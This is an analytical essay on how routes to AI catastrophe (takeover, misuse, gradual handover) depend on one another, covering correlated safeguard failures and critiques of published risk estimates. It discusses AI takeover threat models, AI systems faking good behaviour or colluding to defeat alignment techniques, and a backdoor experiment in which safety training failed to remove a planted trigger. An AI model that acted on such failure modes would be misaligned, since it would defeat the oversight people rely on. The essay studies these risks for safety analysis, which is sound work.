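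Alignment also comes in degrees. At best, partial alignment might prevent a takeover without allowing elaborate misuse. At worst, it might leave a system controllable enough for one catastrophic attack but still liable to turn on its operators later. Both routes would then be open in the same world, and the dependence between them could even be positive. The same could happen if some developers aligned their systems while others failed.

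Some measures reduce the risk of both takeover and misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest slowing the race between developers, requiring outsiders to assess systems before release, and clarifying who is liable for harm. They also favour research on robustness, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when users try to trick it. But if the system's goals were already wrong, robustness would make them harder to correct. Uncertainty about whether governments and companies will adopt these measures makes takeover and misuse positively dependent, because adoption is a shared cause that affects the probability of both.

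Like any shared cause, the trade-off makes the routes dependent only if a forecaster is unsure how it will turn out. Suppose success and failure are equally likely, and success lowers the takeover route from 18% to 2% but raises the regime route from 2% to 18%. The total is then 19.6%, as in the partial trade-off above, instead of the 19% it would be if the routes were independent.

The trade-off between misuse and accident risk matters more for decisions. *The cruel trade-off between AI misuse and AI x-risk concerns*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that a laboratory that considers itself responsible and mainly fears misuse has a reason to race to build a defensive AGI before anyone builds a dangerous one. People who mainly fear accidents and think alignment is hard see racing as among the worst things a laboratory could do.

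### Central control and wide distribution

Boaz Barak's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a similar conflict over who should have access to AI. Governments could restrict the strongest models to trusted users and limit the publication of research. This would make it harder for a small group to get help with a pathogen, but would also leave the most capable systems in few hands, making it easier for those few to take power. Wide access gives courts, journalists and citizens better tools for checking a government, but also helps attackers.

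Control doesn't necessarily reduce every kind of misuse. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because cheap programming would let even a small hospital fix its software and monitor its network around the clock. He therefore thinks getting AI to defenders matters at least as much as keeping it from attackers. He is less sure about biological weapons, and sees restrictions on what models will answer as a way to gain time for stronger defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

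In a rough calculation, whether control or distribution is riskier depends on his view of cybersecurity. Suppose the two policies are equally likely, and each changes the probability of a route from 10% to either 5% or 15%. If control lowers the pathogen route and raises the cyberattack and regime routes, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 31% under control and 23% under distribution. If control also lowers the cyberattack route, the two figures are reversed. Either way the average is 27.3%, very close to the 27.1% for three independent routes. So uncertainty about which policy governments will choose barely changes total risk here, even though the choice itself changes it by about 8 percentage points.

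Barak, who is affiliated with OpenAI and Harvard but writes in a personal capacity, doesn't treat his scenarios as mutually exclusive. He guesses that if AI turns out badly, the cause will be a "hot mess" of several problems, none of them catastrophic alone. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, and then terrorists use it in an attack with serious but limited effects. The American government panics and reserves new models for the laboratories and national security. China starts a secret programme, and eventually one side strikes first while it thinks it has the advantage. The restriction, meant to prevent misuse, helps to cause a war. A list of separate routes could miss this outcome, because the terrorist attack falls short of a catastrophe and the war isn't on the list.

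He thinks a few measures would help in most scenarios, including better technical safety, stronger biological defences and the use of AI by the bodies that oversee governments.

### When the first catastrophe prevents the others

One catastrophe can also make another less likely by happening first. If a pathogen destroyed industrial civilisation, nobody could build the AI system that would otherwise have taken over. Statisticians who study causes of death call such dangers *competing risks*, since a person who dies of heart disease can't later die of cancer.

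A route's probability can therefore mean either the chance that it would occur if nothing else came first or the chance that it will be the first to occur. For example, two independent routes, A and B, might each have a 30% chance of occurring if nothing else came first, with neither tending to be faster. If neither could prevent the other, then out of 1,000 worlds, A alone would occur in 210, B alone in 210 and both in 90. Each route comes first in half of those 90, so it is the first catastrophe in 210 + 45 = 255 worlds, or 25.5%. At least one catastrophe occurs in 510 worlds, or 51%.

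Only one route can come first, so the 25.5% figures describe mutually exclusive events, and adding them gives the correct 51%. Putting them into the independence formula gives 44.5%, which is too low. Adding the two 30% figures gives 60%, which is too high. In the five-route example, each route has an 8.2% chance of coming first if the routes are independent and equally fast. These five chances add up to 41%, but the independence formula would give 35%. Mistakes like this are easy to make with published estimates because some divide the possible outcomes into exclusive categories.

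Pre-emption can also greatly reduce one route's probability and leave another's unchanged. Suppose A and B would each happen in 30% of worlds if nothing came first, and A always arrives before B. A then comes first in 30% of worlds and B in only 21%. Pre-emption never changes the total risk, which is still 51%, because a world counts as soon as it has one catastrophe, even if that catastrophe prevents others.

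For the same reason, each route's chance of coming first gives no information about how the routes depend on each other. Two equally fast routes would each come first 25.5% of the time if they were independent at 30% each, mutually exclusive at 25.5% each, or both on course to occur in the same 51% of worlds. The total risk is 51% in all three cases, but closing off one route would leave a risk of 30% in the first case, 25.5% in the second and 51% in the third.

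The first catastrophe fully pre-empts a second only if it makes the second impossible. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave people able to build AI, and they might be more careful afterwards or more desperate. The second route could then become less or more likely, but this would not change the chance of at least one catastrophe.

### Evidence for one danger can count against another

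If two dangers tend to exclude each other, evidence for one is evidence against the other. *When two existential risks are better than one* (Miller, 2018) applies this to unfriendly AGI and the Great Filter. The Great Filter is whatever stops dead matter from turning into a civilisation that spreads across the stars. Something must stop it almost everywhere, because astronomers see no sign of such civilisations. The filter may be behind us, for example if life very rarely begins, or ahead of us, if civilisations like ours usually destroy themselves.

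*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, an earlier forum post, explains why the two dangers conflict. An unfriendly AI that wiped out its makers would probably spread through space in search of resources. If most civilisations ended this way, we should see their AIs expanding or have already met them. So the more confident someone is that the filter lies ahead, the less likely it is that the filter is AI takeover. A pathogen that ended a civilisation, in contrast, would leave nothing visible from a distance.

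Commenters on the post disputed that an AI takeover would lead to expansion we could see. An AI spreading at almost the speed of light would arrive soon after the first light from its expansion, so an empty sky would be weak evidence against it. Another commenter replied that if such expansion were common, most civilisations that see an empty sky would have arisen much earlier in the universe's history than ours. An AI might also have goals that it could satisfy without leaving its own solar system. The two dangers therefore make each other less likely only to the extent that a hostile AI would expand and we could see it.

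Miller considers what to conclude from convincing evidence for both dangers when at most one can be real. In that case, humanity should possibly be more optimistic than if it had convincing evidence for only one. A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose that, out of 1,000 worlds, danger A is real in 100, danger B in another 100, and neither in the remaining 800. In 900 of the 1,000 worlds, human reasoning about such dangers is reliable and warns of a danger only when that danger is real. In the other 100, it is unreliable and gives or withholds each warning at random, like a coin toss.

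A warning about A alone occurs in 90 reliable worlds and 25 unreliable ones. One of the dangers is real in all 90 reliable worlds and in 5 of the 25 unreliable ones, so the risk is 95 out of 115, or 83%. The chance that B is real falls from 10% to about 2%. Warnings about both A and B never occur in a reliable world, because the two can't both be real. They occur in 25 unreliable worlds, and a danger is real in 5 of them, so the risk is 20%. The second warning lowers the risk because it shows that the reasoning behind the first was worthless.

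The conclusion depends on both warnings coming from the same doubtful source. If they instead come from separate lines of evidence, each ten times as likely to appear if its danger is real as if it is not, the first warning raises the chance that one of the dangers is real from 20% to 58%, and the second raises it to 71%. The second warning still lowers the chance of A, from 53% to 36%, because the first now looks more likely to be a false alarm.

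### Trade-offs and shared causes together

With more than two routes, even a pure trade-off can leave total risk the same as under independence or lower it. Suppose AI systems are equally likely to be obedient or disobedient. Takeover has a probability of 20% if they are disobedient and zero if they are obedient. The three routes in which people misuse AI (the pathogen, the cyberattack and the regime) each have a probability of 20% if the systems are obedient and zero if they are disobedient. The gradual handover of decisions to AI has a probability of 10% in both cases. Every route still has an overall probability of 10%, and total risk is 41.0%, almost exactly what it would be if the routes were independent.

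Takeover never occurs together with any of the three misuse routes, which raises total risk. But the misuse routes are now likely in the same worlds, which lowers it. Three pairs combine takeover with a misuse route and three combine two misuse routes, and their effects nearly cancel.

The result also depends on how AI systems' obedience affects the handover of decisions to them. People might delegate more to systems that behave reliably, or they might lose control sooner if the systems ignore instructions.

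| When the gradual handover is likely | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Only when systems are disobedient | 42.4% |
| Equally in both cases | 41.0% |
| Only when systems are obedient | 39.5% |

A shared cause can act at the same time as the trade-off. In the previous section, competition that was equally likely to be fierce or mild lowered total risk to 39.1% on its own. Adding the trade-off leaves total risk at 39.1% if the handover is equally likely whether or not systems are obedient, and raises it to 40.7% if the handover is likely only when systems are disobedient. The 40.7% figure is within half a percentage point of the independence figure, although no two of the five routes are independent.

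## Safeguards that fail together

To release an engineered pathogen, a small group needs an AI model to give them dangerous help and a DNA supplier to fill their order without noticing its purpose. The model's refusals and the supplier's checks are *safeguards*. A route stays closed unless all of its safeguards fail, and one open route is enough for a catastrophe.

A route becomes more likely when its safeguards tend to fail together, but total risk falls when routes tend to occur together and each keeps the same probability. A condition such as weak oversight can cause both kinds of dependence, so it could raise or lower total risk.

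### Three routes with two safeguards each

Suppose three routes each have two safeguards, a test before release and a monitor afterwards, and each safeguard fails 30% of the time.

| Which failures match | Probability of each route | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 24.6% |
| The same safeguard across all routes | 9% | 9% |
| Both safeguards within each route | 30% | 65.7% |
| All six | 30% | 30% |

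Three routes to catastrophe each have a test and a monitor, and each safeguard has a 30% chance of failing. If all the failures are independent, both safeguards on a given route fail with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, and total risk is 1 − 0.91³ ≈ 25%. If the three routes share one test and one monitor, both fail for all three routes at once, so total risk is 9%. If each route has its own team, whose mistakes make its test and monitor fail together, each route has a 30% probability and total risk is 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%. If a single cause makes all six safeguards fail together, total risk is 30%.

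A cause shared by all safeguards on all routes raises total risk from 24.6% to 30%. This is consistent with the proof that shared causes lower total risk when route probabilities are fixed, because here each route's probability rises from 9% to 30%. Three independent routes at 30% would give a total risk of 65.7%, so the correlation between routes removes most of the increase caused by the correlation between safeguards.

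Perfectly correlated safeguard failures can raise or lower total risk, depending on the number of routes and how reliable the safeguards are. With four routes, total risk is 31.4% if failures are independent and slightly lower if they are perfectly correlated. If the safeguards are better and each fails 10% of the time, perfect correlation raises total risk for up to ten routes. With three such safeguards per route, it does so for up to 105 routes.

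In the five-route example, each route's 10% risk could come from two independent safeguards that each fail 31.6% of the time, or from three that each fail 46.4% of the time. If all the safeguards across the five routes failed together or not at all, total risk would be 31.6% with two safeguards per route and 46.4% with three, compared with 41% under independence. An analyst who knows only the 10% figure therefore can't tell whether a cause shared by all the safeguards would raise or lower total risk.

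Most shared causes make failures more likely without making them certain. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful, with each safeguard failing 10% of the time, or careless, with each failing 50% of the time. Each safeguard still fails 30% of the time overall, but the probability that both safeguards on a given route fail rises from 9% to 13%. If the three routes were independent at 13%, total risk would be 34.1%. It is 30.4%, because catastrophes through different routes tend to occur in the same careless worlds. Treating all six safeguard failures as independent would understate the risk at 24.6%.

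The failure rates alone are consistent with a total risk of catastrophe anywhere from 0 to 90%. The risk would be zero if each route's test and monitor never failed together, and 90% if they always did and no two routes occurred in the same world.

### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Engineers often install two components where one would do, but a single flood or design error can disable both. The *beta-factor model* divides each component's failures into those it suffers alone and those that strike every component together. The fraction that strike together is called β. If each of two safeguards fails with probability q, then

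P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)².

Suppose two safeguards each fail on 1,000 out of 10,000 occasions. If the failures are independent, both fail on 100 occasions, or 1% of the time. If instead a tenth of each safeguard's failures are shared, both fail on those 100 shared occasions. Each also has 900 separate failures, which coincide by chance on about 81 occasions. In total, both fail on about 181 occasions, or 1.8% of the time.

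Shared failures matter more as safeguards improve. If β is still a tenth and each safeguard fails 1% of the time, both fail together about 11 times as often as they would if they were independent. If each fails 0.1% of the time, the ratio is about 100. Rare independent failures almost never coincide, so nearly all the joint failures come from the shared cause.

Adding safeguards can't lower the joint failure rate below βq, where q is the probability that each safeguard fails and β is the share of that probability due to a common cause. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai's *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* considers ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they are independent and 10% if they are perfectly correlated. If β is 0.1, it is 1%, which is 100 million times the independent figure. At that β, adding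 a third safeguard lowers the joint failure rate from 1.8% to about 1.1%, and adding the other seven lowers it by less than another tenth of a percentage point.

*Common-Cause Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a preprint, applies this measure to AI systems that control machinery. It takes β from an international safety standard, IEC 61508, and estimates it for about 30 systems from public descriptions. Most of the designs described as having redundant safeguards had an estimated β above 5%. These estimates are an independent researcher's judgments about designs and have not been peer reviewed. Estimating β for safeguards against an AI takeover would be even harder, because there are no records of those safeguards failing in real use.

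A single event that disables every safeguard affects total risk differently from a careless world. In the three-route example, suppose one event that disables all six safeguards accounts for a tenth of each safeguard's failures. Each route's probability rises from 9% to 10.5%, but total risk falls from 24.6% to 23.8%. If the event accounts for half of the failures, each route's probability is 17.6% and total risk is 22.7%. Total risk exceeds 24.6% only when the event accounts for most of the failures, and reaches 25.4% at four-fifths. When the event occurs, all three routes open at once, which adds no more to total risk than one open route would. In a careless world, each route opens only a quarter of the time, so the extra catastrophes are spread over more worlds.

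### Four layers, any one of which saves humanity

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, apply the logic of safeguards to the survival of humanity over the next few thousand years. They use the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which each slice of cheese is a layer of protection, its holes are the ways it can fail, and an accident needs a hole in every slice. Their four layers are:

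1. Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity.
2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would make AI that powerful.
3. Alignment: powerful AI systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity.
4. Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy humanity.

The probability of destruction is the chance that the technical plateau fails, times the chance that the cultural plateau fails given that the technical one has, and so on through all four layers. If each layer has a 50% chance of working after the earlier ones have failed, the result is 6.25%. At 90% each it is 0.01%, and at 10% each it is 65.6%. For someone who puts each layer's chance of working between 5% and 25%, the paper gives a range of roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower end should be 32%, which is 0.75⁴.

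They think the chance of destruction is at least 5%. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of working, keeping the risk below 5% requires at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works. They doubt that anyone can be that confident. They expect AI systems to compete with people for resources and control, and they think oversight depends on fallible bottlenecks, such as the people who write the monitoring code.

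The paper describes the challenges facing the four layers as "structurally independent", but its calculation doesn't require independence, because it multiplies conditional probabilities. The danger is that someone will estimate the probability for each layer separately and enter those estimates as if they were conditional.

Suppose humanity is equally likely to be competent, in which case each layer works 90% of the time, or incompetent, in which case each works 10% of the time. Each layer alone has a 50% chance of working, but all four fail in 32.8% of worlds, more than five times the 6.25% above. Because each failure is evidence of incompetence, the correct chance to enter for each layer is its chance of working given that the earlier ones failed, which is 50% for the first layer, 18% for the second, 11% for the third and 10% for the fourth.

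Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the layers are related. If AI becomes very powerful, the best way to oversee it will probably be with other AI, which works only if somebody can align the overseer. Grossi divides oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and gives them equal weight. If alignment has failed, only half of oversight's 50% chance of success remains, and the probability of destruction rises from 6.25% to 0.5³ × 0.75, or 9.4%. If banning dangerous research is added as a third kind of oversight, only a third of the 50% remains, and the probability rises to 10.4%. The rise from 6.25% to 9.4% is a 50% increase, though Grossi describes it as roughly 33%.

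These figures depend on how Grossi divides up oversight. If there were ten equally likely methods and only one could work without aligned AI, the same reasoning would give 11.9%. This is a version of the relabelling error, because only the list of methods has changed. The premises also conflict. Grossi assumes that successful alignment guarantees successful oversight by AI, so if alignment has a 50% chance of success, oversight by AI must succeed at least 50% of the time, not the 25% that an equal division implies. If oversight's overall chance of success stayed at 50%, it would have no chance of working after alignment had failed, and the probability of destruction would be 12.5%.

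Grossi's underlying point doesn't depend on these numbers. Anyone who gives oversight a 50% chance of working has to consider how much that oversight relies on trustworthy AI. Cappelen and colleagues' formula already accounts for this, because it uses the probability that oversight works *given* that alignment has failed, but it's easy to forget that condition when choosing a number.

Trying one safeguard can also weaken another. Grossi imagines that an accident prompts a ban on AI research and funding dries up, but a powerful system appears anyway, mostly by improving itself. Researchers would then know less about how to control it than if they had kept working. Grossi compares this to nuclear power, where research slowed after the major accidents and countries kept running older, less safe reactors.

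One layer's failure can also make another layer more likely to succeed. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that an AI accident might persuade governments to agree on a ban. In their example, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030, so nobody bans further development, and a more powerful AI destroys humanity in 2040. If early failures of oversight make a ban more likely, the two layers are less likely to fail together, and the probability of destruction is lower than it would be if they failed independently.

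Grossi adds a catch-all layer for ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. If that layer has a 50% chance of working, it halves the 6.25% risk to 3.1%, and four unknown layers at 50% each would reduce it to 0.4%. But both figures assume that the unknown layers are as likely to work after the known ones fail as before. If they worked only when a known layer also worked, they would not reduce the risk.

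In their response to another critic, Cappelen and colleagues accept in principle that omitting possible ways of surviving makes their estimate an upper bound, though they doubt that it is much too high. They are happy to add a fifth layer, in which aligned AIs restrain misaligned ones. That layer would depend heavily on alignment, because if nobody can align any AI, there will be no aligned AIs. The estimate is an upper bound only if the figures for the listed layers already allow for dependence. Someone who enters 50% four times in the competence example gets 6.25% when the true figure is 32.8%.

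Some layers protect against several routes. Cappelen and colleagues define the technical plateau so that it rules out both rogue AI and terrorists who use AI to destroy humanity. Alignment does much less against terrorists. In the three-route example, suppose all the routes share one safeguard, each route also has its own, and every safeguard fails 30% of the time. Each route still has a 9% probability, but total risk is 0.3 × 65.7%, or 19.7%, because a catastrophe requires the shared safeguard and at least one of the other three to fail.

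### Alignment techniques and their shared failure modes

Dung and Mai examine whether alignment techniques would fail in the same circumstances. They consider seven techniques and seven *failure modes*, which they define as conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They judge from published research and their own reasoning whether each failure mode would threaten each technique.

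Four of the techniques work with the usual method of building AI models, which is to train them on large amounts of text and then adjust their behaviour. One uses feedback from people, and another uses feedback from AI. A third, representation engineering, alters the model's internal activity. In the fourth, weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.

The other three would change training more. Debate trains two AI systems to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task into pieces that weaker AIs can do, and developers train a stronger AI on the combined result. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

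| Condition | Techniques likely to fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost or the loss of performance | Amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI capabilities jump suddenly or become extreme | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | Amplification |
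| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Amplification, Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Checking a task is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | All except Scientist AI | None |

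The paper's discussion and its summary table disagree on three of the entries marked unclear: the two for amplification and the one for Scientist AI's vulnerability to jumps in capability.

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share almost all their weaknesses. All three fit the usual training method, which makes them easy to adopt but also makes them fail together. For example, if evaluators can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, all three reward the wrong answer. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these techniques alone carries a high risk.

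An experiment by Hubinger and colleagues is direct evidence that safeguards can fail together. They gave a model a backdoor that made it misbehave whenever a certain phrase appeared. Training on human feedback, fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, and training against adversarial prompts could all fail to remove it, even in combination. Because the experimenters planted the backdoor, the result doesn't show how often such behaviour would arise naturally.

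Dung and Mai think the most promising affordable combination is debate with representation engineering. Debate might expose a model that fakes good behaviour, which representation engineering could miss, while representation engineering might withstand collusion and sudden jumps in capability. They say the pair prevents almost all the failure modes, but both techniques would be vulnerable if good behaviour in training didn't carry over to new situations. It is also unclear whether developers can add debate to the usual training method, and techniques add layers of protection only if they can be used together.

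Their analysis also supports choosing a less reliable technique if it fails in different circumstances. Suppose an existing technique fails 10% of the time. If a second technique also fails 10% of the time but shares four-fifths of its failures with the first, both fail together about 8% of the time. If the second technique instead fails 40% of the time, independently of the first, both fail together 4% of the time.

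The comparison can't be used to calculate β for any pair of techniques, because it doesn't estimate how likely each failure mode is. If two techniques share five weaknesses, each with an independent 1% chance of arising, the chance that at least one arises is 4.9%. Two techniques that share a single weakness with a 20% chance of arising are more likely to fail together, although they would look safer in the table.

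Two techniques can share a weakness without always failing together. Suppose a condition that weakens both arises 20% of the time, and each then fails half the time, independently of the other. If they never fail otherwise, each fails 10% of the time and both fail together 5% of the time. Both would fail together 1% of the time if their failures were fully independent, and 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated.

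Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and accept that both lists are incomplete. They leave out monitoring, safety evaluations and government controls, which they consider promising additional layers because they work so differently from training. The shared weaknesses are therefore evidence only about training techniques, and the other layers might be less closely linked.

### Dependence inside a fault tree

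In Barrett and Baum's fault tree for a catastrophe from superintelligence, positive dependence between a gate's inputs raises the output probability of an AND gate and lowers that of an OR gate. The tree contains no probabilities, but its arrows from safety measures to the events they influence show several places where dependence could enter.

For example, they suggest that boards reviewing AI research could both block risky projects and require developers to contain any superintelligence they build. A catastrophe requires that someone builds an AI capable of improving itself to superintelligence and that containment fails. Suppose the review boards are equally likely to work or fail. If they work, each condition has a 20% probability, and if they fail, each has an 80% probability. The probability that both conditions hold is then 34%, compared with 25% if they were independent.

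The date when someone builds the AI could have the opposite effect. Barrett and Baum note that building it earlier might make its self-improvement slower and easier to contain, but would leave less time to learn how to give it safe goals. Suppose early and late dates are equally likely. Containment fails 20% of the time if the date is early and 80% if it is late, while attempts to make the goals safe fail 80% of the time if it is early and 20% if it is late. If the two failures are independent for any given date, both happen 16% of the time, compared with 25% if they were independent overall.

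The part of the tree that deals with safe goals has OR gates beneath what is in effect an AND gate. Barrett and Baum divide the approaches to making the goals safe into mathematical proofs of safety, human training of the AI as it improves itself, and any other approach. Each can fail in five ways, such as a mistaken theory or a coding error, and each failure can happen before or during the AI's self-improvement, so there are ten ways for each approach to fail and thirty in all. If one successful approach is enough to make the goals safe, humans fail only if all three approaches fail.

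Suppose each of the thirty failures has a 5% probability.

| Which failures match | Probability that one approach fails | Probability that all three fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 6.5% |
| The same failure across approaches | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| All ten failures within each approach | 5% | 0.0125% |
| All thirty | 5% | 5% |

Matching failures has the reverse effects here from those in the three-route example. Matching them across approaches raises the danger, because a mistake such as misunderstanding what a safe goal is would defeat every approach at once. Matching them within an approach makes that approach safer, because the same number of failures then falls in fewer worlds. Matching all thirty lowers the probability from 6.5% to 5%, whereas matching all six safeguards in the three-route example raised the total.

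Barrett and Baum think that encouraging safety research could influence all thirty failures, though by different amounts. Uncertainty about whether that research will succeed is therefore a shared cause within and across approaches, and its net effect depends on which failures it influences most.

Positive correlation between failures also makes it matter less whether the gates that Barrett and Baum left undecided are ANDs or ORs. Two independent failures at 10% each give 1% through an AND gate and 19% through an OR gate. If each failure has a 50% chance of occurring given the other, the figures are 5% and 15%. If the two always occur together, both figures are 10% and the choice of gate makes no difference.

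## What published arguments and estimates assume about dependence

People who publish estimates of AI catastrophe seldom say how the routes depend on one another, so readers have to infer the assumption from the arithmetic. An author who multiplies the unconditional probabilities of avoiding each route has assumed that the routes are independent, while one who adds the routes' probabilities has assumed that no two can both occur. Others list dangers without doing any arithmetic, which leaves readers to choose an assumption about dependence themselves.

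### Lists of scenarios and chains of premises

Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, described four ways AI systems could gain a decisive advantage over people, and noted that none excludes the others. For example, an AI that had slowly acquired power might later find a way to make itself far more capable. He gave no probabilities, so his list doesn't imply any particular total probability.

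Sotala extended the list of scenarios in a book chapter, which he summarised in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018). The scenarios now differ in how large an advantage the AI gains, how capable it is when it turns against people, where its capabilities come from, how it gains the freedom to act, and whether there is one such AI or several. He wanted to answer critics who point out, correctly, that any single detailed story is unlikely.

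Someone could wrongly treat each combination of features in Sotala's four example scenarios as a separate route. The scenarios use two levels of advantage, two thresholds for turning on people, three sources of capability, three ways of gaining freedom, and one AI or many, which makes 72 combinations. If each had a 1% probability and all were independent, the probability of at least one would be 51.5%. But all 72 need an AI that is both able and inclined to act against people, so counting them separately repeats the relabelling error on a larger scale.

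Sotala describes two reasons to expect positive dependence. An AI disaster that "merely" killed millions could weaken institutions and international coordination, and a second AI project might then fail more badly. If several hostile AIs exist, each has a reason to act before its rivals, even with a poor chance of success, so attempts would tend to cluster.

Carlsmith's 2021 report multiplies the probabilities of six premises to get a 5.1% chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI. The first premise is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced capabilities that can plan and understand their strategic position (65%). The others are that there will be strong incentives to build them (80%), that aligned versions will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive (40%), that some misaligned system will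 cause more than $1 trillion of damage by seeking power (65%), that this power-seeking will grow until humanity permanently loses power (40%), and that the result will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each figure is conditional on the earlier premises, so the product doesn't assume that the steps are independent. But it covers only one route, and conditioning doesn't protect against errors of judgment that shift every figure in the same direction. A slightly more pessimistic outlook can double the product. Raising each of the first five figures by 15% of its value, for example from 40% to 46%, moves the product from 5.1% to 10.3%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%.

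Soares's 2022 post puts the risk of ruin above 90%. He lists things that must go right but declines to multiply their probabilities together. He also says some of them can substitute for one another. For example, very good technical solutions might make up for poor teamwork or weak global coordination.

*AI doom is not only disjunctive* replies that some items on Soares's list are nearly certain once the others hold. It puts one above 95% and says another has basically already happened. Such items lengthen the list without adding much risk. If survival needs ten independent conditions that are each 80% likely, its probability is 11%, but it rises to 30% if five of them are 98% likely. Soares can accept this because his estimate rests on his low opinion of humanity's competence, not on the number of items.

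Dependence between routes also matters little at his figure, because someone who accepts 90% for misalignment alone must put total risk between 90% and 100%, whatever they think about misuse.

### From one AGI project to many

The same reply to Soares makes its own estimate, treating each AGI project as a separate chance of disaster. It assigns a 35% probability that the first AGI will have goals that give it a reason to take over if misaligned, 25% that its developers then fail to align it, 75% that it gets access to real-world resources, and 80% that it is powerful enough to succeed. The product is 5.25%. More pessimistic inputs of 65%, 85%, 85% and 95% give 45%.

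The author then puts the overall risk at about 25%, because people will probably build many AGIs, but also calls the projects' outcomes "highly correlated". The paper gives no calculation connecting this figure to the earlier one. If every project had a 5.25% risk and all were independent, the total risk would be 23.6% for five projects and 27.6% for six. If the projects were correlated, it would take more of them to reach the same total, and how many more depends on the form of the correlation.

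| Correlation between any two projects | Projects needed for 25%, beta distribution | Projects needed for 25%, two worlds with the good one safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 to 6 | 5 to 6 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 10 | No number is enough |
| 0.3 | 17 | No number is enough |
| 0.5 | About 130 | No number is enough |

In the two-world model, the total risk can never exceed the chance of a bad world. If each project has a 5.25% risk, a correlation of 0.17 makes that chance 25%, and any higher correlation keeps the total below 25% however many projects there are. The beta distribution has no such ceiling, so enough projects always take the total past 25%. "Highly correlated" and "about 25%" are therefore compatible only if there are a great many projects or the risk per project rises later.

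The author expects the risk per project to fall as people get better at aligning and monitoring AI. If the risk started at 5.25% and fell by a fifth with each project, the total risk from an unlimited series of independent projects would not exceed 23.4%. But the author also expects developers outside the leading laboratories to be less careful. One project at 5.25% followed by two at 10% gives a total risk of 23% if all three are independent.

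One of the author's conclusions still holds however the projects depend on one another. If the first project accounts for 5.25 points of a 25% total risk, the other 19.75 points, nearly four-fifths, must come from worlds where the first AGI did no lasting harm.

### Ord's table of existential risks

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that each of several dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within about a hundred years. He also gave a total, so readers might look to the figures for an implied view of dependence. Aird (2020) recorded most of the figures in a database of existential risk estimates, and the rest appear in Aird's essay *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*.

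| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each |
| Natural pandemics, supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 each |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

The book also has an entry at one in a billion, which is too small to affect the total. The total risk must lie between 10%, the largest entry, and 19.0%, the sum of all the entries. If the dangers were independent, it would be 17.8%. Ord's total of one in six, or 16.7%, is slightly lower, which might suggest that he saw mild positive dependence between the dangers.

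Ord's "one in six" is too heavily rounded to show whether he assumed independence. It could stand for anything from about 15.4% to 18.2%, which includes the 17.8% that independence would give.

Ord's total of one in six could also be consistent with mutually exclusive dangers. His listed entries sum to 19.0%, which would round to one in five, but he rounded the entries too. If his unrounded figures were 1 in 10.5 for AI, 1 in 35 for each of the next two dangers and 1 in 55 for the fourth, the sum would be 17.4%, which still rounds to one in six.

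The figures are also consistent with strong positive dependence. If the total is 15.4%, the bottom of the range, about 38% of the worlds with some other catastrophe would also have an AI catastrophe, compared with 10% under independence. The rounded total is too imprecise to distinguish this case from one in which the dangers never coincide.

Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three. For AI alone that means a range of 3% to 30%, which is wider than dependence could produce if the individual estimates stayed fixed. *Critical review of The Precipice* (Fodor, 2020) quotes Ord's remark that the total is "very sensitive to the estimates of the top few risks". Fodor put the risk from unaligned AI at 0.05% and the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%. Replacing Ord's two estimates with these lowers the sum from 19.0% to 5.7%,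 although Fodor's AI figure covers only one pathway and he warned against taking either number seriously.

The meaning of the entries is also uncertain. Because one catastrophe can pre-empt another, adding the entries gives the right total only if each is the chance that its danger comes first. Separately, Aird points out that it is unclear whether "unaligned AI" includes deliberate misuse or a gradual handover of power to AI. Ord discusses both in the same chapter but gives neither its own entry. Because the table has only one entry for AI, it gives no information about how the routes to an AI catastrophe depend on one another.

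### Adding, bounding and leaving the rule open

The forum post *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* divides the risk from AGI in two. Its estimates are 9.1% for catastrophes caused by loss of control and 16.9% for others, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that AI made more likely. Its total, 26.0%, is the sum of the two. The total would be 24.5% if the two risks were independent and 16.9% if they overlapped completely.

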